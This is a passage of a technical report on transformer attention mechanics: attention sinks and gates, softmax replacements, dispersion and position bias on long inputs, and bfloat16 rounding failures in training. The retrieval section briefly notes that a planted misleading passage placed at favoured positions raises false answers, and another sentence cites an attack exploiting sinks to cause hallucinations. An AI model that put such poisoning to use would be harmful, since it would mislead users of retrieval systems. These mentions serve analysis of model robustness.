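The proof also doesn't show how many sinks a language model needs. Sun and colleagues' model trained only on late positions still used softmax and predicted text as well as the original, but its sink ratio was 8.0% instead of 46.0%. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a softmax model by changing only its training objective, though their models had only about a million weights. Softmax forces a sink only when a head must output zero for some tokens and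 something useful for others, and how often that happens depends on training.

### Gates on the attention output

A model can keep softmax if its heads have another way to output nothing. Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply each head's output by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the layer's normalised input, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. Since $\sigma(-4)$ is about 0.018, an entry of $-4$ in $XW_\theta$ removes more than 98% of the corresponding entry of $Y$, whatever the attention weights are.

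The researchers compared over 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights and dense models (those without experts) with 1.7 billion. For the main comparison, they trained each of the larger models on 400 billion tokens, while the longest run of the dense model used 3.5 trillion. The table shows results for the larger models. The activation column gives the largest internal value in each layer, averaged over layers.

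| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On each entry, limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

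The gate limited to the range 0.5–1 adds as many weights as the best gate but can't shut a head off. With it, the sink remains almost as strong, which supports the explanation that sinks let heads output nothing. A gate on the values removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which is further evidence that sinks and massive activations are separable.

Extra weights don't explain the better predictions either. Adding 16 query heads adds as many weights as the best gate does, but reduces perplexity only to 5.953. Sun and colleagues reproduced the gate's effect in a separate 7-billion-weight model (the last row of their table). Rizwan and colleagues did not see it in their tiny models, but that is weak evidence against results from models thousands of times larger.

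Gates also made training more stable. In the run on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gated model had far fewer loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). In a separate test on one trillion tokens, a 48-layer model without a gate failed to train at a high learning rate (the size of the training steps). With the gate, training succeeded and the model reached a perplexity of 7.078, compared with 7.363 for the ungated model at a lower rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that training is more stable because smaller activations reduce rounding errors in bfloat16, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The gate adds less than 2% to running time.

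Gating helped much more with long inputs after the researchers extended the models' input limit without further training. They first trained the 1.7-billion-weight models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. The researchers then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens by changing how the models encode positions. At the new limit, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. The extension also lowered their scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.9 and 37.9.

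Sinks therefore did little harm at the lengths used in training. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model depends on a sink pattern that the new position encoding disrupts, but they have no theory of why.

### Harms and uses

Massive activations make it harder to store a model's internal values in fewer bits. Suppose software converts a list of numbers to whole numbers from −127 to 127, using one scale for the whole list. If the largest entry is 1,053, each step represents 8.3, and every entry between about −4.1 and 4.1 becomes zero. If the largest is 94, each step represents only 0.74. Sun and colleagues' results show that extra normalisation can reduce this problem without removing the sinks.

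Developers can also break a model by deleting its attention sink. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens, and discarding the oldest ones is an obvious way to save memory during a long conversation. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work in which predictions collapsed when the first few tokens were discarded, but keeping four of them prevented this. Attackers can also exploit sinks, and Ran-Milo cites an attack that does so to cause hallucinations in models that accept images and text.

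Other sinks share information instead of helping a head do nothing. Fesser and colleagues distinguish the two types in vision transformers by the size of the sink's value, which is near zero in a do-nothing sink. What they call a broadcast sink has a value of ordinary size, so the head adds nearly the same list of numbers to every token that attends to the sink.

The researchers confirmed the difference between do-nothing and broadcast sinks by changing the sinks' values in trained models. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero had little effect on the model's final representation of the image, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted that representation. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero changed the representation substantially. Substituting the value of a sink from another image changed it much less than substituting an ordinary token's value. This suggests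 that, in the heads they tested, broadcast sinks sent largely the same message for every image, with little information about the particular picture.

Fesser and colleagues then trained vision transformers with two possible replacements. One was the Qwen team's gate, and the other was a separate pathway that computes a weighted average of all tokens and sends it back to each of them. They combined this pathway with a training penalty on sharing the same information through attention. The table shows the number of broadcast sinks per image, accuracy on ImageNet, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's features can be used to outline objects.

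| Design | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy | Outlining objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gate | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Separate pathway | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Gate and separate pathway | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

The standard model had 0.25 do-nothing sinks per image. The gate eliminated these, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. The design with the fewest broadcast sinks performed worst on both tasks, so counting sinks is a poor way to judge a model.

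It is unclear whether gates have the same side effect in language models. Qiu and colleagues' main measure covers only the first token, so it would miss a broadcast sink at any other token. They do report that the gate strengthened an existing tendency in the final layer to concentrate on individual tokens.

### Replacements for softmax and their use in released models

Gates leave the softmax weights unchanged, but other designs let the weights themselves approach zero. Sigmoid attention applies $\sigma$ to each score separately, so the weights have no fixed total. Another option adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

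$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For ten tokens that all score −5, ordinary softmax assigns a total weight of 1, whereas this version assigns only 0.063. Replacing the 1 in this version's denominator with a learned positive number lets each head learn how low the scores must be before it gives the tokens almost no weight. Ran-Milo's theorem doesn't apply to these designs, because their total weight can be arbitrarily close to zero.

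Some recent models use gates, often together with linear attention. Linear attention summarises earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size and does not use softmax, so its weights need not sum to one. Qwen3-Next adopted the Qwen team's gate (Shen and Shen, 2026, *Gated Sparse Attention*) and also uses Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). The AliceAI model has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

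Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 69 linear layers and 24 gated attention layers, according to its model card. According to Kimi's announcement (2026), the gated layers make attention more selective. The model accepts inputs of about a million tokens, eight times the longest input in the Qwen team's tests, but Rizwan and colleagues found no published measurements of its attention sinks at that length.

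## Transformers on long inputs

Softmax weights sum to one however many tokens there are, so every token added to an input takes some attention from the others. A head that concentrates on one token in a short text can spread its attention thinly over a long one. A model can also fail to distinguish between two different long inputs, and it often makes less use of material in the middle of a long input than at either end.

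### How attention spreads as inputs grow

Suppose a token attends to $n$ tokens whose scores all lie between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta = M - m$ be the spread of the scores. The numerator of a softmax weight is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in its denominator is at least $e^m$. Every weight $\alpha$ therefore satisfies

$$\alpha \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^\delta}{n}$$

If the spread of the attention scores stays fixed, all the attention weights shrink towards zero as the input grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this dispersion and prove that it eventually happens in every head of a transformer that uses softmax attention over its whole input. Because the vocabulary is finite, each layer is a continuous function, and attention only averages values, the numbers inside the model stay within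 limits that do not depend on the input's length, and so do the scores.

The proof doesn't say how long the input must be. If one token leads all the others by $\delta$, its exact weight is

$$\frac{e^\delta}{e^\delta + n - 1}$$

which is also the largest weight possible with that spread. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The spread averaged 5.69 across its heads, and the largest was 14.78. The formula gives these weights for the leading token:

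| Spread | 4,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | 6.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 14.78 | 99.8% | 96% | 72% |

So an average head can't single out one token even in a text of 4,000 tokens, while the head with the largest spread could still do so in a book. In the larger Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.74, enough for one token to keep half the head's attention until the input reached about 165 trillion tokens. Whether dispersion matters in practice depends on which heads a task relies on. The table also overstates the lengths that heads can handle, because it assumes every other token scores at the bottom of the range, and in real heads some score closer to the top.

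Some tasks don't need a sharp focus. Deciding whether most bits in a string are ones depends on the average of all the bits, which may be why the small transformers described earlier could do it on strings eight times longer than any they were trained on. Finding the largest number in a list does need a sharp focus, because the answer depends on a single item.

### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set, using training sets of at most 16 items. They then tested the network on larger sets to measure length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training.

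They also tried a correction called adaptive temperature, which does not change the trained weights. It measures how evenly the head spreads its attention and, if the spread is too even, divides the scores by a number below 1 to sharpen the attention. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten training runs.

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
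| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gain from sharpening attention never exceeded 3.9 percentage points. Sharpening helps only if the right item has a high score, and on large sets a wrong item sometimes scores highest. Dividing the scores by a number close to zero would then give the wrong item nearly all the attention. Veličković and colleagues call their correction ad hoc and stress that the theorem still applies to it.

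The correction worked better when a model could adapt to it. Gemma 2B gained nothing from it when it was added only after training, partly because numbers in the test tasks often covered several tokens, so focusing on one token was the wrong goal. Using it during fine-tuning as well improved the model's results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

Sparse attention goes further by giving irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a sparse design with length-dependent scaling still found the largest of 4,096 items with more than 60% accuracy, far higher than softmax's accuracy with or without adaptive temperature. It also reversed sequences four times as long as those in training with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 0% for softmax. But no method tested could sort sequences more than four times the training length.

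### When two long inputs become indistinguishable

Dispersion also makes it hard for a model to notice one extra token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare an input with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They prove that the model's final representations of the last token, from which it predicts the next one, become arbitrarily close as the inputs grow. They call this representational collapse, and the argument runs layer by layer:

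1. The last token enters the first layer as the same list of numbers in both inputs.
2. Attention adds a weighted average of all the tokens. The extra copy has only a tiny weight in a long input, so the two averages are almost equal.
3. The next layer therefore receives almost the same numbers in both cases, and the argument repeats.

When an attention head averages over a long input, one more token may change the average so little that rounding erases the change. Suppose a head attends equally to every token in an input of one 0 followed by 99 1s, and each token's value is its digit. The average is 0.99. Adding another 1 raises it to about 0.9901. Bfloat16 stores both averages as 0.98828125, so later layers cannot use this head's output to distinguish the two inputs.

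The theorem applies only when the last token is a repeat, because otherwise the residual connections would carry the difference straight to the output. It also requires that information about positions fade with distance, so a different way of encoding positions might avoid the collapse.

When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the 1s in a string, the model's representations of strings that differed by a single 1 became nearly identical at about 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct, a simple remedy for anyone who controls the input's format. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits saves memory but makes the problem worse, because coarser rounding erases the difference in shorter inputs.

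Another reason softmax attention has difficulty counting is that it computes averages, which depend on proportions and not on totals. Without position information or a causal mask (which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens), the strings 10 and 1100 produce the same averages. Real language models have both, but they still count badly. When Gemini 1.5, a large Google model, was asked to count the ones in a string, its accuracy fell quickly as the string got longer. For strings of about 100 ones or more, it often answered 100, which suggests that it was defaulting to a familiar number. Asking it to work step by step did not solve the problem.

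### Routes from each token to the output

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini for the last digit of a long run of 1s followed by a 0. It began to answer 1 when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit. A hint to check carefully also helped, as did using a sequence that alternated 1s and 0s.

The researchers explain this loss of information, which they call over-squashing, by counting the routes by which a token can influence the prediction. In a model with three layers and five tokens, information from the first token can reach the last position by 15 routes, because at each layer it can move to a later token or stay where it is. The fourth token has three routes and the last token has one. To bound a token's influence on the output, the researchers multiply the attention weights along each route, adjusted for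 residual connections and normalisation, and add up the products. They prove that the token's influence is at most a constant times this sum.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, and its proof treats the attention weights as independent of the input. An early token with many routes may still have little influence if the weights along those routes are small. The theorem therefore makes the failure on the last digit plausible but does not prove that it had to happen.

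### Does the architecture neglect the middle?

Language models often answer best when the relevant passage is near the start or end of the input and worst when it is in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the pattern begins before any training. In an untrained model, all attention scores are near zero, so each token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each of four tokens contributes to the last position after two layers of this averaging.

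| Design | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Half attention, half residual connection | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Causal masking increases the influence of the first token because every later token's attention average includes it, while residual connections increase the influence of the last token because they carry it forward unchanged. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Over $H$ layers of attention without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through a very long input is proportional to $(\ln \frac{1}{x})^{H-1}$, which grows without limit near the start.

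Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, using gradients to measure how strongly a small change at each position would affect the output. The measured and predicted rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. Training increased the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions from about 100 to about 1,000.

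In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to trained models with up to 176 billion weights. They measure how much each layer relies on attention and on its residual connection, and also account for position encodings that favour nearby tokens. Across 30 combinations of models and texts, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the length of the input. A theory without residual connections was off by 0.62 because it predicted that nearly all the influence would come from the first token.

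Both studies measure influence without testing whether a model finds a fact. Chowdhury says the bias can perhaps be overcome, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval failures for future work. Influence also isn't always U-shaped. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tracked it layer by layer in four trained models on windows of ten words. The preference for recent words grew with depth, while the preference for the first words was weak and mostly confined to early layers. Shuffling the words barely changed these profiles, so they come from the models rather than the texts, but the test can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

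### Effects of tasks, training and input length

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) produced the U-shaped recall pattern through their choice of training tasks. They trained models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start at the beginning, while models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the middle worst. A Llama model with a billion parameters recalled nearly everything, though it also began its answers from either end.

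The preference for the beginning of the list also depended on the architecture. After training on the whole-list task, a recurrent network that reads items in order showed this preference, but T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to all the others, did not. Disrupting the attention sinks in the GPT-type models removed the preference but made the models worse at recalling whole lists, so the sinks were part of how these models solved the task.

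The position where a model is least accurate also depends on the length of the input. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) placed short stories with the relevant facts at the beginning, middle or end of longer texts. They tested six models whose maximum inputs ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the text filled up to about half of the maximum, accuracy was lowest for facts in the middle. In longer texts, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. Causal masking and residual connections are the same at every length, so they alone can't explain this change. Veseli and colleagues suspect it occurs because the models saw mostly short texts in training.

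In the same experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B answered 82% of reasoning questions correctly when it could also answer a simple question about the matching stated fact, and 38% when it could not. When models had found the fact, its position had much less effect on their reasoning accuracy.

Training can reduce the bias without changing a model's design. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a language model that initially had trouble with facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. After more training on long texts, it retrieved these facts much more easily. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined search models, which choose passages for a language model to read. Versions of one model inherited the bias of their training data, and training on balanced data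 reduced the effect of an answer's position by 77% to 84%.

The uneven influence of positions meets this report's test for an architectural weakness because it appears across random weights. The evidence for errors is different, because the same designs make many or few of them depending on their training and the length of the input.

### Position in retrieval systems

Many products search a collection of documents and put the best passages into the model's prompt. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that a passage's position in the prompt made little difference in such systems. With one relevant passage among four harmless ones, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged only from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the relevant passage was. The researchers then tried different arrangements of the top five passages from a real search.

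| Order of the passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best match first | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Best match last | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Best matches in the model's favoured positions | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Likely distractors in its neglected positions | 70.8% | 75.5% |

No ordering of the retrieved passages performed significantly differently from a random one. Good search engines return misleading passages, which look relevant but lack the answer, along with useful ones. More than 60% of questions had at least one highly misleading passage in the top ten. A position the model favours increases the influence of misleading passages as much as that of useful ones, so the effects roughly cancel. Someone who plants a misleading passage could exploit the model's preference for certain positions. Such a passage led the model to answer falsely in 36% to 44% of cases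 when it was at the beginning or end of the input, and in 28% to 34% when it was in the middle.

These prompts held only five or ten passages, so the result may not carry over to very long inputs. It may not hold for other kinds of data either. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found a clear U-shape in systems that retrieve both images and text, and found that order affected them more than it did with one kind of data alone.

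### Scaling attention with length

To keep half the attention, a token must lead $n-1$ equal rivals by $\ln(n-1)$. That is 8.3 for 4,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. Training could produce larger leads only through larger weights, but a designer can multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the input. Scalable-Softmax, one of the methods that *TabICLv2* (2026) reviews, multiplies them by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. A lead of $g$ then gives the weight

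$$\frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg} + n - 1}$$

which approaches one as $n$ grows if $sg$ is above 1, and zero if it is below. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show in a simplified model that scaling must grow like $\ln n$. With less, all tokens collapse towards a single direction. With more, each token attends only to itself and the tokens stop exchanging information.

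However, no single rule for scaling attention scores suits every head. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top one. Suppose one token in 100,000 scores 5.69 higher than each of the others. Multiplying all the scores by slightly more than 2 gives that token half the attention. If 100 of the other tokens score only 1 lower than it, the scores must be multiplied by 4.6 to get the same result.

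Position encodings and scaling work best together. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so that scores reflect the distance between tokens. YaRN, a method for extending such models to longer inputs, also adjusts the temperature to the new length. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested a newer encoding scheme, HyPE, with the scaling factor

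$$s_t = \log_a(t + a)$$

at position $t$. If $a$ is 1,000, for example, the factor is 1 at the start and 2 at position 999,000. Without scaling, the model could find a hidden sentence only in texts not much longer than those in training. A constant factor of 1.5 helped, and the growing factor helped most.

Engineers also apply such scaling to models that are already trained. *SharpDraft* (2026) uses it in small draft models, which propose tokens for a large model to check. The large model accepts fewer of these tokens as the text gets longer. The scaling is meant to slow this decline by keeping the draft model's attention on the most relevant tokens.

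### Long inputs in the models of 2026

The best models improved quickly during 2026. In a common test, the model must reproduce a specified one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, lists scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. The programmer Simon Willison later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range on OpenAI's eight-item test, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

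Developers can miss a decline in performance on long inputs if they test only shorter ones. GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on shorter inputs, but it accepted at most 256,000 tokens. The steep drop beyond that length became visible only with GPT-5.4, which accepts a million.

Longer inputs still reduce accuracy more when a model must combine many pieces of information. In GraphWalks, the input lists the connections of a large network, and one task is to trace outwards from a given point. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On another GraphWalks task, where the model only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

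Scores like these can't show how much of the progress came from architecture, since training on long texts also helps. Models can also avoid some of the difficulty by taking notes. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes. Such notes can put an important fact from far back in the input close to where the model needs it.

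## Rounding errors in training and inference

The number format bfloat16 rounds most of the numbers that pass through a model. For example, it stores 0.99 and 0.9901 as the same number, which is one reason a language model can miss an extra token in a long input. Rounding errors can also build up during training until the model stops learning, and they can make a trained model answer the same question differently.

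### What a 16-bit number keeps

Computers store a number as a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. This is why $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0: the first sum needs 22 digits, and the usual 64-bit format keeps about 16. Neural networks mostly use shorter formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between numbers just above 1 | Largest number |
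|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| Bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

Bfloat16 has about the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number, so very small gradients rarely become zero, as they can in float16. However, it is less precise than either format. The gaps between the numbers it can store widen as the numbers grow, and between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. A running total that repeatedly adds 1 gets stuck at 256, because 257 is halfway between 256 and 258 and the standard rule rounds it down. For this reason, most software multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running totals in 32 bits.

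*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how the order of addition can change the result. In bfloat16, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives 1.0078. If the 1 comes second, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the result is 1. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give 1.0043.

### Flash attention and errors that add up

Attention on 100,000 tokens involves up to ten billion weights per head. Flash attention avoids storing them all by processing the keys and values in blocks and keeping only running totals. In exact arithmetic, it gives the same result as ordinary attention. But for more than two years, developers reported that GPT-2 models trained with flash attention in bfloat16 could learn normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded.

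Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure and replayed the same training batches while changing one part of the computation at a time. Flash attention in the second layer alone was enough to cause the explosion, and replacing it in that layer alone prevented it. Within the layer, the fault came from small errors in the attention output $O$. To compute gradients, flash attention multiplies $O$ entry by entry with the gradient of the loss for $O$, and adds up the products to get one number $\delta_T$ for each token $T$. An error in $\delta_T$ changes the gradient of the query weights by

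$$\alpha \sum_T (\text{error in } \delta_T)\,(PK)_T^\top X_T$$

where $X_T$ is the token's input, $(PK)_T$ is the average of the keys weighted by its attention, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The failure then develops in four steps:

1. Before taking exponentials, the software subtracts the highest score, so the token with that score gets $e^0 = 1$. If several tokens tie for the highest score, their values all enter the sum at full size.
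2. In the affected entries of $O$, most of these values were negative. The sum of two such values often needs one more bit than bfloat16 has, which puts it halfway between two storable numbers. Small negative contributions from other tokens then tip it downwards. In one addition, the exact result was −4.70399, just past the midpoint between −4.6875 and −4.71875. It became −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the sum of the two values fits, rounding removes only the small contributions, so the error is positive but tiny.
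3. The gradient for $O$ was negative in the same entries, so its product with the negative errors made $\delta_T$ too large.
4. The matrices $(PK)_T^\top X_T$ were similar across tokens and training steps. The errors therefore pushed the weights in the same direction each time, until the weights grew too large and the loss exploded.

Ten thousand rounding errors of equal size add up to 10,000 times one error if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 100 times one error if their signs are random.

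If several tokens tie for a positive highest score, Qiu and Yao's remedy subtracts a multiple of that score, such as twice its value, instead of the score itself. All the exponentials are then below 1, which prevents the biased rounding. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so in exact arithmetic the output stays the same. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps and a larger one for 100,000 steps, both without an explosion.

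Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, tested whether the sign of the errors matters. They injected the rounding error from a faulty version of attention into otherwise accurate training, and all five runs collapsed. When they randomised the signs of the error but kept its size, none of the four runs collapsed.

### Failures in standard attention code

Xie and colleagues also found that the collapse depended on how the software stored its running totals. Training collapsed after 700 to 1,400 steps in all six runs with a re-implementation of flash attention that keeps these totals in bfloat16. It did not collapse in either of two runs with standard flash attention, which keeps them in 32 bits. Those two runs may have been too short to show a collapse, however, because they lasted only 4,900 steps and Qiu and Yao's model failed after more than 6,600.

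Rounding errors in standard code can disrupt training long after it begins. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 450 million weights using FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation of attention. Training appeared normal for 25 billion tokens, but then the size of the gradient grew a thousandfold. The software never reported an error, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention.

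Part of the cause was a rounding error in the softmax step that developers already knew about. The rest came from rounding the gradients of the attention scores to bfloat16. Softmax weights sum to one, so the score gradients for each token should sum to zero, which makes the query gradient depend only on how the keys differ from each other. Rounding breaks the zero sum, so anything that all the keys have in common enters the query gradient as an error.

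Suppose the gradients for four scores are $1 + \frac{3}{1024}$, $-1$, $-\frac{3}{1024}$ and 0. Bfloat16 rounds the first to 1, and the sum becomes $-\frac{3}{1024}$ instead of 0. If all four keys have 65,536 as their first entry and the scaling factor is 1/8, the first entry of the query gradient should be 0. It is instead

$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 65{,}536 \times \left(-\tfrac{3}{1024}\right) = -24$$

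The researchers' correction, GProj, measures the sum left over after rounding and subtracts it in proportion to the attention weights. The table gives the median error of the query gradient on inputs saved from the failing model. It also gives the typical size of the scores in one affected layer after each version trained on 33.6 billion tokens.

| Attention code | Error in query gradient | Typical attention score |
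|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 51,057 |
| With the softmax step repaired | 219% | 49,158 |
| With the repair and GProj | 0.34% | 7 |
| 32-bit attention | 0.38% | 7 |

Repairing only the softmax step prevented the explosion, and the final loss was just 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with 32-bit attention. However, the errors in the affected layers' gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves, which someone monitoring only the loss would have missed. GProj made each training step 4.7% slower, while an optimised version of 32-bit attention made it 33% slower. The tests covered one model size and one type of processor.

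Training with Qiu and Yao's published code stalled within the first few billion tokens in this setting. Chen, Dong and colleagues attribute this to underflow, in which numbers become too small to store. If the highest score is 200 and the software subtracts 400 from every score, no exponential exceeds $e^{-200}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

### Growth of attention logits

The enormous scores in the table are an example of a common problem in training transformers. An attention score, or attention logit, is the product of a query and a key, and training changes both. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, write the change in the scores after one training step as approximately

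$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q\,(\Delta K)^\top + (\Delta Q)\,K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of one query. The larger the queries are, the more a change in the keys matters, and vice versa. With a single number for each, raising both from 1 to 1.01 raises their product by 0.02, but raising both from 10 to 10.01 raises it by 0.2.

Large query and key weights also magnify rounding errors. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang et al., 2025) proves an upper bound on the rounding error in a simplified transformer's output. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, and it grows faster when the product of the query and key matrices is large. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. In simulations with random weights, the median error was orders of magnitude below the mean, so a few rare cases dominated the average. The paper recommends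 computing attention scores and softmax in higher precision than the rest of the model.

Query-key normalisation limits attention scores by rescaling every query and key vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, before taking their dot product. The dot product is then at most $d$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a score of at most $\sqrt{d}$, which is 8 for $d = 64$. Many models also learn a scale for each entry, which can raise this limit.

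Clipping, which Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K2 model, multiplies an attention head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ only when the head's highest score $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With a threshold of 100 and a highest score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which lowers the score to 100.

Anson and Aitchison compared these methods on models with about a billion weights. Clipping did not prevent instability at the highest learning rate they tried. Normalisation gave the best results with ordinary attention, but it is impractical for multi-head latent attention, a design that saves memory by never computing the full queries and keys during inference. They propose training such models with a lower learning rate for the query weights as the key weights grow, and a lower learning rate for the key weights as the query weights grow. With this method, training was stable at every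 learning rate they tested, and results were better than with clipping in that design. Their runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so they would not have seen late failures like the one in FlashAttention-3.

Xie and colleagues' experiments explain why a remedy applied to queries and keys can work even when the rounding error starts elsewhere. In one set, they left the faulty attention code running and supplied accurate gradients to one part of the model. None of eight runs across four model designs collapsed when the query and key weights received accurate gradients, but seven of eight did when the feed-forward networks received them. In another set, they rounded only the gradients of the feed-forward or value weights to four bits. The query weights still grew out of control and all four runs collapsed, but none of four did with query-key normalisation.

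They also compared remedies by applying each one at the same point in a failing run, when a measure of its highest attention scores first passed 30. The table shows the final training loss for two runs with each of the first two remedies and one run with the third. For scale, guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8.

| Remedy | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Clipping the queries and keys | 3.67 and 3.70 |
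| Changing what softmax subtracts | 6.45 and 8.07 |
| Cutting the learning rate to a tenth | 6.65 |

The second remedy is the same kind as Qiu and Yao's, but they used theirs from the start of training. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict their result, though it suggests that the method can't rescue a run whose scores have already grown. Switching on query-key normalisation at the same point also rescued both runs. In longer tests, three runs with this late normalisation and three with normalisation from the start all lasted 60,000 steps, while three unprotected runs collapsed before step 9,000.

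### Late loss spikes in the output layer

Rounding can also destabilise the last layer, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes "time-bomb spikes", in which a model trains well for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. All the models in the study used query-key normalisation, so growing attention scores were not the cause.

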